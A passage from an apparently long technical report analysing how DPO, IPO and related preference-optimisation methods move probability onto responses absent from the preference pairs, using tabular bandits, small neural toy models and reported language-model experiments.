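- At $t = \log(b/a)$, the two compared responses have swapped their reference probabilities and the unseen mass is back at $c$.
- Beyond that point it stays below $c$, and it tends to zero if $t$ keeps growing.

If $a \ge b$, the unseen mass falls from the first step. The reference in the counterexample of Xu and colleagues has $a = b$, so even if $y_3$ had a small positive probability, tabular training would have reduced the unseen mass. If there are many unseen responses, $c$ is their total probability. Training multiplies each of their probabilities by the same factor, so the response with the highest reference probability gains or loses the most.

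### Where the rejected response's probability goes

For a single step, let $k$ be the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. To first order in $k$, the probabilities change by

$$\Delta\pi_1 = k\,\pi_1(1-\pi_1+\pi_2), \qquad \Delta\pi_2 = -k\,\pi_2(1+\pi_1-\pi_2), \qquad \Delta\pi_3 = k\,\pi_3(\pi_2-\pi_1)$$

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula of which these are a special case. In it, the change in the chosen response's probability depends on the inner product between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. When responses share parameters, that inner product can be large enough to make the chosen response less likely. When every response has its own parameter and there is only one preference pair, $\Delta\pi_1$ is always positive, so the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses cannot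 both fall.

The total probability of unseen responses can still rise. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), this happens when the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities have a negative sum, as they do whenever the rejected response loses more than the chosen one gains.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the loss with respect to the two probabilities instead of the logits. The ratio of the rejected response's gradient to the chosen one's is then $-\pi_1/\pi_2$. For $\beta < 1$, the gradient on the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the gradient on the chosen response vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses. But training a softmax policy changes logits, and in a table the two logit gradients have equal size at every step and never exceed $\beta$.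 They also claim that the chosen response eventually declines too, but this depends on the two responses sharing tokens and patterns, which a table cannot represent.

### Unanimous labels: a temporary rise

Let the reference be (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), with every label favouring $y_1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Shift $t$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (unseen) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.693 |
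| 0.896 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.380 | 0.608 |
| 1.792 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.859 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.437 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.313 |

In the first step, half of the probability that $y_2$ loses goes to $y_1$ and the other half to $y_3$. The probability of the unseen response $y_3$ peaks near 0.38, returns to 0.3 when the policy is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and then falls towards zero. With a learning rate of 1, the peak comes after about 19 steps and the return to 0.3 after about 39. If training stopped at step 19, DPO would have favoured the unseen response, although the loss would still be far from its minimum. Changing $\beta$ affects only how fast the policy moves along this path.

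The same reasoning extends to the disjoint pairs of Fisch and colleagues, where some minimisers of the loss put nearly all their probability on unseen responses. Full-batch gradient descent on a tabular policy does not approach these minimisers if it starts at the reference policy. Every pair then goes through the same shift $t$, which grows without limit, so the probability of unseen responses tends to zero and the chosen responses come to share all the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

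### Divided labels: 96% on the unseen response

A lasting rise is possible if the judges disagree. Suppose the reference policy is (0.0001, 0.6, 0.3999), $\beta = 0.1$, and 70% of the labels favour $y_1$, which the reference almost never produces.

The gradient averaged over the labels is proportional to $0.7 - \sigma(m)$, so training stops when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$. This gives $m = \log(7/3) = 0.847$. Since $m = 2\beta t$, the shift is $t = 4.24$ and $e^{t} = 69.2$.

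| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.3999 |
| Factor after training | 69.2 | 1/69.2 | 1 |
| Product | 0.00692 | 0.00867 | 0.3999 |
| Trained policy (products rescaled) | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.962 |

After training has converged, the policy produces $y_3$, which appears in no preference comparison, about 96% of the time. The policy has learned from the labels, which raised the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by a factor of 4,784, from 1 in 6,000 to about 0.8. But $y_1$ started so low that 69 times its reference probability is still less than 1%. The rejected response, $y_2$, has lost nearly all its probability, and almost all of that has gone to $y_3$.

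Common training metrics would not reveal this. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, the preference accuracy implicit in DPO's objective measures how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the policy than under the reference. Here the policy is counted as correct on every comparison that $y_1$ won, yet it generates $y_1$ less than 2% of the time.

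With unanimous labels and the same reference, the unseen mass would rise only temporarily, but at a learning rate of 1 it would stay above its starting value for about 320 steps. With the 70% labels, training happens to stop at $t=4.24$, just before the peak at $t=4.35$.

### A reward table gives the same policy

When every response has its own parameter, training a separate reward model from zero leads to the same 96% as DPO.

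Write $s_y = \beta(z_y - z_y^{\text{ref}})$ for each response. This is the implicit reward up to a constant, and it is zero for every response when training starts. The DPO loss equals the reward-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ evaluated on the table $s$, because only differences matter. A DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $s$ as follows:

$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\beta^2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_R(s)$$

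This is gradient descent on a reward table with learning rate $\eta\beta^2$. The DPO policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s_y/\beta}$, which is the exact KL-regularised optimum for the reward table $s$. DPO and the pipeline therefore give the same policy after every step and at convergence, for any set of pairs, provided the reward table starts at zero, the learning rates match, and the pipeline's second stage is exact.

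In the example, the reward table converges to (0.424, −0.424, 0). With $\beta = 0.1$, exact KL-regularised optimisation multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{4.24}$, $e^{-4.24}$ and 1. These are the factors in the table above, so the pipeline also puts about 96% on $y_3$.

When the reference has full support, the two methods have the same set of solutions, and from these starting points they also reach the same one. This result depends on the starting value of the reward for $y_3$. If the reward table began at (0, 0, −0.5), training on the labels would never change the last entry, and the pipeline would give $y_3$ about 15%.

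Azar and colleagues offer a different reason why RLHF may be more robust in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply, and this keeps the final policy nearer the reference. When every response has its own parameter, the equivalence makes this a claim about regularisation and stopping time, because a DPO run stopped at the matching step would give the same policy as an underfitted reward table.

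### Is 96% a mistake?

Whether the trained policy is bad depends on the true reward of $y_3$. Suppose the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 0.424 and −0.424, which produces the 70% labels. If the true reward of $y_3$ is zero, the reward table is correct and the trained policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. If it is −3, judges would prefer even $y_2$ to $y_3$ about 93% of the time, and the optimum would be about (0.44, 0.56, 0).

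| True reward of $y_3$ | Expected reward, reference | Expected reward, trained policy | Expected reward, KL-regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.254 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| −3 | −1.454 | −2.889 | −0.048 |

In the second row, training has roughly doubled the expected loss. Both rows have the same preference data and the same trained policy, so no method that uses only these labels could distinguish the two situations.

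Training has mostly moved probability from $y_2$ to $y_3$, so the rise in unseen mass is not an error in itself. It increases expected reward if the true reward of $y_3$ is above −0.449. This threshold is slightly below the reward of $y_2$ because a little of the probability that $y_2$ lost went to $y_1$.

### The bandits of Azar and colleagues

Azar and colleagues compared DPO with IPO on tabular bandits. Their regularisation parameter $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. IPO's target is a difference of $1/(2\tau)$ between the two log-ratios.

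The simplest case has two actions, a uniform reference, and a judge who always prefers $y_1$. DPO converges to a policy that always chooses $y_1$, whatever the value of $\tau$. IPO gives $y_1$ a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$. So $\tau$ determines how far the final policy lies from the reference under IPO, but not under DPO.

They then trained policies with three logits on sampled preferences, using Adam for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and repeating each run with ten random seeds. The first dataset compares each pair of actions once, with $y_a$ beating $y_b$ and $y_c$, and $y_b$ beating $y_c$. DPO again converged to a policy that always picks $y_a$, whatever the value of $\tau$. IPO stayed near the reference when the regularisation was strong. If the reference is uniform, solving the IPO loss by hand gives probabilities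 for $(y_a, y_b, y_c)$ of about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at $\tau = 1$ and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at $\tau = 0.1$. Every action appears in this dataset, so it tests only how the methods treat unanimous labels.

The second dataset is more relevant, but as printed it would not produce the result described in the text, where DPO excludes an action because it never wins and IPO keeps it when regularisation is strong. The printed dataset contains only two judgements, $y_a$ over $y_b$ and $y_b$ over $y_a$. The action $y_c$ appears in neither, so neither loss moves its logit, and full-batch training with either method would stay at the reference. The reported result would fit a dataset in which $y_c$ loses at least one comparison and wins none, because lowering its logit then always reduces the DPO loss and its probability goes to zero. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion only about actions that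 have lost every comparison, not about actions that nobody has compared.

A final bandit has four actions and partly cyclic preferences. Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau = 0.1$, IPO picks $y_4$, which beats each other action 75% of the time, while DPO picks $y_1$, which beats $y_2$ 99% of the time. However, DPO would not pick $y_1$ under the printed preferences if all pairs were compared equally often, because a Bradley-Terry fit would then rank actions by their expected number of wins, which is 2.25 out of 3 for $y_4$ and 1.49 for $y_1$. The reported result may differ because of how they sampled the data.

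### Finite and infinite targets

Unanimous labels are common in small datasets. If judges truly prefer $y_1$ 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it with probability 0.51. When they do, the DPO target for $m$ is infinite instead of $\log 4 = 1.39$, the value for the true preference. As Azar and colleagues point out, an infinite target removes the regularising effect of $\tau$ on the final policy.

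For unseen responses, the consequences are less straightforward. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss are all functions of the margin alone, so with one pair they move a tabular policy along the same path and differ only in where they stop. An infinite target eventually drives the unseen mass to zero, while a finite one can leave it above its starting value. Here are the final policies for the reference (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) when every label favours $y_1$:

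| Method | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, $\tau = 1$ | 0.143 | 0.522 | 0.335 |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.3$ | 0.291 | 0.330 | 0.379 |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.777 | 0.031 | 0.191 |
| DPO, any $\tau$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the more extreme reference (0.0001, 0.6, 0.3999), IPO at $\tau = 0.06$ stops with 96% on $y_3$, even though the labels are unanimous.

In an appendix, Azar and colleagues acknowledge that their own loss does not determine the probability of an unsampled action. In their example, the reference is uniform over three actions and the data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the loss has infinitely many minimisers. If the judge always prefers $y_1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, tabular gradient descent from the reference reaches the minimiser at about (0.92, 0.01, 0.08). The policy (0.0993, 0.0007, 0.9) is another minimiser, but this training does not reach it.

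Fisch and colleagues also obtain finite targets, by training the policy so that differences between its implicit rewards match those of an explicit reward model. If trained only on the same two responses, this method has the same limitation as IPO. But it needs no labels once the reward model exists, so a developer can include pairs that contain $y_3$. They prove that the policy recovers the KL-regularised optimum for the target reward if the pairs cover all responses. The quality of the result then depends on how accurately the reward model scores $y_3$.

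### Theorems about missing responses

Two later papers claim that DPO leaves the probability of a missing response unchanged. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state this for one gradient step, for both unlimited and finite data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state it for a missing response with high reward, and conclude that DPO has no mechanism for making such a response more likely.

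These theorems are correct for logits but false for probabilities, even for a tabular policy. One gradient step from (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 1, raises the probability of the missing response $y_3$ from 0.300 to 0.307. The proof by Pan and colleagues treats the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each response as free to change independently of the others. But if the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ change and that of $y_3$ does not, the probabilities generally no longer sum to one, and normalizing them changes the probability of $y_3$.

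Their practical warning still holds in a modified form. DPO can make a missing response $y_3$ much more or much less likely, but in a table the direction depends on the current probabilities of the compared responses, not on the quality of $y_3$. Pan and colleagues also show that when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the DPO optimum is the reference probability times $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, rescaled, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies with which a response appears as chosen and as rejected. For a missing response this ratio is 0/0, so the formula does not determine its probability.

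Comparing every response removes the ambiguity. Shi and colleagues prove that tabular DPO converges when the pairs are drawn uniformly from all actions, training starts at the reference, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gradient is exact. After $T$ steps at their chosen learning rate, the difference between any two implicit rewards is within $0.588^T$ of the true difference, or below 0.005 after ten steps. Training therefore converges to the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward.

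The choice of comparisons also affects the speed of convergence. For a bandit with three actions and rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1, Shi and colleagues show that uniform sampling can shrink the error by no more than a roughly constant factor per step. They propose mixing uniform pairs with pairs that compare a response of high implicit reward with one of low implicit reward. The error bound after $T$ steps is then $0.611^{2^T-1}$, which is below 0.001 after four steps. Both schemes sample at least some pairs uniformly, so no action is left out.

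Preference data cannot cover every response a language model could give, but the tabular calculation limits how much probability the unseen responses can gain when every response has its own parameter. Training multiplies the probabilities of all unseen responses by a common factor. If their total probability before training is $c$, this factor cannot exceed $1/c$, because their total probability afterwards cannot exceed one. In the three-action examples, $c$ was 0.3 or 0.4, which left room for a large increase. When the compared texts have a combined probability of $10^{-60}$, $c$ is almost exactly one and no unseen text can gain noticeably. If a language model trained with DPO begins to favour a text that appears in none of its pairs, the cause must be the parameters that this text shares with others.

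## Bandits with neural networks: how training on one pair moves other responses

When every response has its own parameter, training on a preference pair changes only the logits of the two compared responses. A neural network computes all its logits from the same weights, so a training step that separates the chosen response from the rejected one also moves the logits of responses outside the pair. It can move them further than the logit of the chosen response. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

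### One step on a shared vector

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden vector. Its last layer has a separate list of output weights $w_y$ for each token $y$, and computes the token's logit as the inner product $z_y = w_y \cdot h$. If every response is a single token, this layer is a complete bandit policy.

Suppose training changes $h$ and leaves the output weights alone. The gradient of the DPO loss then moves $h$ along $w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}}$. A step of size $s$ in that direction changes every logit by

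$$\Delta z_y = s\; w_y \cdot (w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}})$$

This change is zero for an unseen response in a table, but here it is zero only if the unseen response's weights are at right angles to the difference between the other two responses' weights.

Three responses have output weights $w_{\text{chosen}} = (1,1)$, $w_{\text{rejected}} = (1,0)$ and $w_{\text{unseen}} = (0,2)$. Training starts at $h = (0,0)$, which makes the reference policy uniform. The difference between the chosen and rejected weights is $(0,1)$, so one unit step in that direction raises the chosen logit by 1, leaves the rejected logit at 0 and raises the unseen logit by 2.

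| Step size $s$ | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.049 |

The loss falls at every step because the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one keep rising. The chosen response still loses probability. Its logit goes up, but the unseen logit goes up twice as fast, and a softmax responds only to differences between logits. (For an infinitesimally small first step the chosen probability would not change at all, since its logit rises at exactly the average rate of the three. After that the unseen response weighs more in the average, and the chosen response falls behind.)

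Unanimous labels eventually drive the probability of the unseen response to one in this example, whereas with a tabular policy they drive the unseen mass to zero. IPO, with regularisation parameter $\tau$, would stop at $s = 1/(2\tau)$, which leaves a probability of 0.506 on the unseen response at $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$.

### Training the output weights as well

Real training usually changes the output weights too, which has an opposing effect. The gradient adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen response's weights, subtracts the same multiple from the rejected response's weights, and leaves the unseen response's weights unchanged. This part of the update equals the tabular one scaled by the squared length of $h$. It has no effect at the start, when $h$ is zero, and grows as $h$ grows.

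If both parts train at the same small learning rate, the path has an exact solution. Let $H$ be the second coordinate of $h$ (the first stays at zero). The second weight is $(1+\sqrt{1+2H^2})/2$ for the chosen response and $(1-\sqrt{1+2H^2})/2$ for the rejected one.

| $H$ | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.058 | 0.616 | 0.163 |
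| 1.25 | 0.344 | 0.027 | 0.629 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.000 | 0.115 | 0.000 |

Now the rise is temporary. The unseen response's probability peaks at about 0.63, and the chosen response eventually overtakes it. But the loss is almost zero by the time the two are level, so the gradient is tiny, and at $\beta = 1$ reaching that point takes about eight times as many steps as reaching the peak. A run of ordinary length could easily end with the unseen response still more probable. So shared parameters can move probability to an unseen response, but whether it stays there depends on which weights move and when training stops.

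### Where the probability goes in a language model

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study the same mechanism in language models. They call it *likelihood displacement* when the preference loss and the probability of the chosen responses both fall. They treat the hidden vectors and the output weights as free parameters and show that, for one pair of single-token responses, the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to $w_z \cdot (w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}})$, plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. The unseen tokens that gain most are therefore those whose weights align best with this difference.

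The chosen token does worse when its weights resemble the rejected token's, because the difference between the two sets of weights then does little to raise its probability. It also does worse when the weights of tokens that already have a high probability align with that difference.

To test this, they used prompts from the Persona dataset, each containing a statement that the model must accept or reject in one token. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. This is a bandit with one preference pair, where every other token in the vocabulary is an unseen response.

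| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; "Yes" in several spellings |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
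| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training a tabular policy on one pair always raises the chosen response's probability, so a tabular policy could not produce any row of this table. The rejected token also lost probability, so the total probability of tokens outside the pair must have grown by at least as much as the chosen token's probability fell. For Llama-3-8B trained on "Yes" over "No", that increase is at least 0.96.

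Much of this increase was harmless. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the gaining responses are as good as the chosen one, as another spelling of "yes" surely is. They call it catastrophic when the gaining responses are much worse, which happened mostly when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The two-weight example suggests why, if the first weight represents negation and the second represents being a usual short answer to a question. "No" has both, "Never" has only the first, and "Yes" has a lot of the second. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negation and leaves the feature in which "Yes" is strongest. These labels are invented, but Razin and colleagues did find that the difference vector often has a large component at right angles to the chosen token's weights, which they offer as the reason probability can go to tokens with unrelated or opposite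 meanings.

The table gives the largest drop in probability at any point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. It does not show the final probabilities, and a displaced response can recover before training ends. Razin and colleagues saw similar drops when they used IPO instead of DPO and when they skipped the fine-tuning epoch, so neither the logistic loss nor that epoch is necessary for the effect.

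Kim and colleagues observed a smaller version of this effect. After a single gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and most other responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely, although their theorem implies that the probability of a response missing from the data should not change. They attribute the increase to correlations in meaning between responses. When they instead took one step on a full set of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

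For longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in a *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

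A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. One experiment tested whether the score predicts displacement by training separately on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken at five score percentiles. The probability of the chosen responses fell more at higher percentiles and rose at the low end. Edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall.

The score predicts how much probability the chosen response loses, but not which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any response's log-probability, though they concede that when responses have many tokens, it is hard to say in general what kind becomes more likely.

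### The 8-by-8 experiment

Xu and colleagues added an experiment with a trained network to their three-action counterexample. They created 8 prompts and 8 responses and chose the best response to each prompt by hand, so that the best responses lie on the diagonal of an 8-by-8 table. They then randomly generated only a few preference pairs for each prompt, all consistent with these choices. The policy and the reward model were both multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, simple feed-forward networks) that took the prompt as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one marking the prompt.

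DPO raised the probability of several responses that the preference pairs did not cover. Xu and colleagues quantify only one of these rises, from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23 after training. The reward model also wrongly gave some uncovered responses high scores. PPO, trained against this reward model, still gave those responses low probabilities and learned the optimal policy.

This is evidence that real training can produce the outcome that the counterexample only permits, but how often it does so is unknown. Xu and colleagues do not report the number of random seeds, $\beta$, the network size or the training length for this experiment, or any sweep over settings. Their appendix gives settings only for the language-model runs. They give no average for the unseen mass, so a reader cannot tell from the text whether the rise to 0.23 is typical of the grid or extreme.

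Could a table have produced the same rise? With plain gradient descent, each comparison adds to one logit exactly what it takes from another, so the changes in a row of logits sum to zero. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the probability of an unseen response can then grow by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{n\,G}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $G$ is the geometric mean of their reference probabilities. If the reference is uniform, $G = 1/n$ and the factor is at most 1, so an unseen response can never gain. The rise from 0.11 to 0.23 is a factor of 2.1, which would require $G$ to be below about 0.06 for that prompt, compared with 0.125 for a uniform row. So unless the reference was quite uneven, shared parameters must have caused at least part of the rise. There is a simple check for anyone who repeats the experiment: in a table, all unseen responses to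 the same prompt change by the same factor, whereas in a network some can rise while others fall.

Xu and colleagues credit PPO's success to its explicit KL penalty, but this explanation seems incomplete. Moving from a uniform distribution over eight responses to near certainty on one produces a KL divergence of about $\log 8 = 2.08$. Raising one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 and shrinking the others in proportion produces a divergence of only 0.058. A penalty weak enough to allow the first change could hardly have prevented the second.

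A more likely reason is that the reward model, despite its errors, still scored the diagonal response highest. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.5 in reward multiplies the odds by $e^5 \approx 148$, so moderately inflated scores for other responses would have little effect on the policy. If so, PPO would have failed on any prompt where an unseen response received the top score. The DPO policy may also have been further from convergence, but without the training lengths this is a guess.

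### Dispersion in a 4-by-10 toy model

Yan and colleagues tracked the probabilities throughout training, not only at the start and end. Their toy model has 4 prompts and 10 responses, and the policy is a three-layer MLP with one-hot inputs. They label the first four responses as chosen, the next four as rejected and the last two as unseen. Each prompt has one optimal response, which training pairs with another response drawn at random from the mini-batch. To imitate pretraining and fine-tuning, they first trained the network to match probabilities they had set by hand, then ran DPO for 500 epochs.

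At first the probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell. Later the probability of the chosen responses began to fall too, and probability moved to the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues call this the dispersion effect. They plot the average probability of the unseen responses but do not report its values.

The late decline of the chosen responses is the most informative part of this experiment because it cannot happen with a tabular policy. In a table, a response that wins all its comparisons always has the fastest-growing logit, so its probability can only rise. The decline must therefore come from parameters that the responses share in the network.

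Yan and colleagues' explanation, a dominant gradient on the rejected probability together with shared tokens, does not fit the toy model well. The model's responses are single output units with no tokens in common, so they can share only the network's weights. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues derive the gradients on the logits of individual tokens and find that those from the chosen and rejected responses are similar in size. They conclude that DPO may not make the generation of a single token numerically unstable. Since each response in the toy model amounts to a single token, the shared weights are the better explanation.

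They also caution that the toy model exaggerates the effect. It trains on the same few pairs repeatedly, whereas a language model typically trains on each pair only a few times.

### Does it help if the model writes its own pairs?

A preference pair is *on-policy* if the model in training generated both responses, and *off-policy* if they came from elsewhere. Yan and colleagues simulated the difference by giving on-policy responses a starting probability of 0.12 and off-policy responses 0.02. Dispersion was smallest when both responses were on-policy. In that case, the optimal response's probability peaked at about 0.6, and the unseen responses gained very little. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the on-policy rejected response starting higher and so taking longer to vanish, which delays the harmful phase.

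However, the ten probabilities must sum to one, so changing the starting values also changes how much is left for the two unseen responses. If all four responses of each kind start at the stated value, the amounts are:

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Initial unseen mass |
|---|---|---|
| on-policy (0.12 each) | on-policy (0.12 each) | 0.04 |
| off-policy (0.02 each) | on-policy (0.12 each) | 0.44 |
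| on-policy (0.12 each) | off-policy (0.02 each) | 0.44 |
| off-policy (0.02 each) | off-policy (0.02 each) | 0.84 |

In the condition with the least dispersion, the unseen responses also started with almost no probability. Even if training tripled it, their total would be only 0.12 and would barely show on a plot. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of on-policy pairs from the effect of a small initial unseen mass. Adding more responses of each kind, so that the unseen mass started at the same level in all four conditions, would have separated the two.

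Razin and colleagues used DPO on on-policy pairs to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests, but the models refused less often. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model itself and preferred refusals to answers that complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to compliant answers.

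This resembles the "No" over "Never" example on a larger scale. When a model samples twice from its own distribution, it often produces two versions of the same answer, which may differ in ways that have little to do with quality. Training on responses that other models had written and human raters had labelled did not cause the drop. Nor did training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting for length. So in these experiments, the similarity of the two responses mattered more than who had written them.

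The toy model of Yan and colleagues has no counterpart to this, because its output units do not start out with similar or opposite meanings. Their result and that of Razin and colleagues can both be right, because on-policy pairs avoid training on text that the model would rarely write but are also more likely to be near-duplicates.

### One parameter for three responses

Unseen responses are not needed for shared parameters to mislead DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* demonstrates this with three responses and a policy that has a single adjustable number $\theta$:

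$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)$$

Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability 1/3. The true rewards of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 2, 3 and 1, so $a_2$ is the best response and $a_3$ the worst. Making $a_2$ more likely requires a negative $\theta$, but any negative $\theta$ also makes $a_1$ less likely than $a_3$, even though $a_1$ is better.

Suppose most of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Judges prefer $a_1$ in 73% of them. The policy can fit this only if $\theta$ is positive, which lowers the probability of $a_2$.

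Which way DPO moves depends on the mix of comparisons, and there is a simple threshold. Let $n_{13}$, $n_{12}$ and $n_{23}$ be the numbers of comparisons of each kind. Differentiating the loss at $\theta = 0$ shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction when

$$n_{13} > 2\,n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}$$

The following policies are the exact minimisers at $\beta = 1$, with unlimited labels in the stated proportions. The last row shows the best this restricted policy can do on the KL-regularised objective if the reward model is accurate.

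| Comparisons $n_{13} : n_{12} : n_{23}$ | $\theta$ | Probabilities of $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 18 : 1 : 1 | 0.60 | 0.54, 0.16, 0.30 | 1.87 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| KL-regularised optimum | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, training has halved the probability of the best response and left the policy worse than it was at the start. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk about this work, Gopalan says that there is no general way to predict whether a given set of preferences will lead to a good or bad outcome. The threshold predicts the outcome for the toy problem, but only because we know the true rewards, which DPO is supposed to work without.

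This failure has a different cause from the others. In the three-action counterexample of Xu and colleagues, a few comparisons with $y_3$ would have determined its probability. Here judges have compared every pair an unlimited number of times, the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum. More labels in the same proportions would not change the result. The paper points out that the example meets the coverage condition of Song and colleagues, with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never above 3, so good coverage alone does not guarantee a good policy.

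Missing data can make the result worse, though. If judges compare only $a_1$ and $a_3$, DPO settles at $\theta = 1$, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The mechanism is the same as in the shared-vector example, with output weights of 1, −1 and 0, but here the unseen response, $a_2$, loses probability even though it is the best of the three.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training and discards these numbers afterwards. A constraint lets them absorb only the part of the reward that would not, to a first approximation, change the optimal policy. In the example, the rewards (2, 3, 1) split into $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which the policy can express, and $(2.5, 2.5, 1)$, which the extra numbers absorb. AuxDPO then arrives at $\theta = -0.5/\beta$ whatever the proportions of the comparisons, as long as some of them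 involve $a_2$. This agrees with the KL-regularised optimum when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ it moves $\theta$ only half as far as the optimum, though the expected reward still rises to 2.20.

If no comparison involves $a_2$, AuxDPO's extra numbers can fit the labels perfectly for any value of $\theta$, so the loss does not determine the policy. AuxDPO corrects for a restricted policy but cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

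## A tree of action sequences: DPO, IPO and SLiC with one preference

A language model builds a response through a series of choices, whereas a bandit policy picks a whole response at once. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues modelled this series of choices with a small tree in which each path from the root represents a response. They trained a network on a single preference between two paths and then computed how much probability the other paths received. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

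### The tree and its training data

The tree is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a decision problem with several steps in which each action leads to a new state. From the start state $s_1$, the actions $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead to $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$. From each of these states, the same three actions lead to three leaves, for nine in total, $s_5$ to $s_{13}$. At a leaf the policy picks one more action, but all three actions lead to the same end state.

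In the analogy with text, a state corresponds to the text so far, an action to the next token, and a transition to adding that token at the end. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe language models with the same kind of MDP, in which different token sequences never lead to the same state.

Training had two stages. In the first, the policy learned to imitate three demonstrations. In the second, it trained on one preference pair.

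| Actions | Leaf | Demonstration? | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_1, a_0$ | $s_9$ | yes | chosen |
| $a_0, a_0, a_0$ | $s_5$ | yes | rejected |
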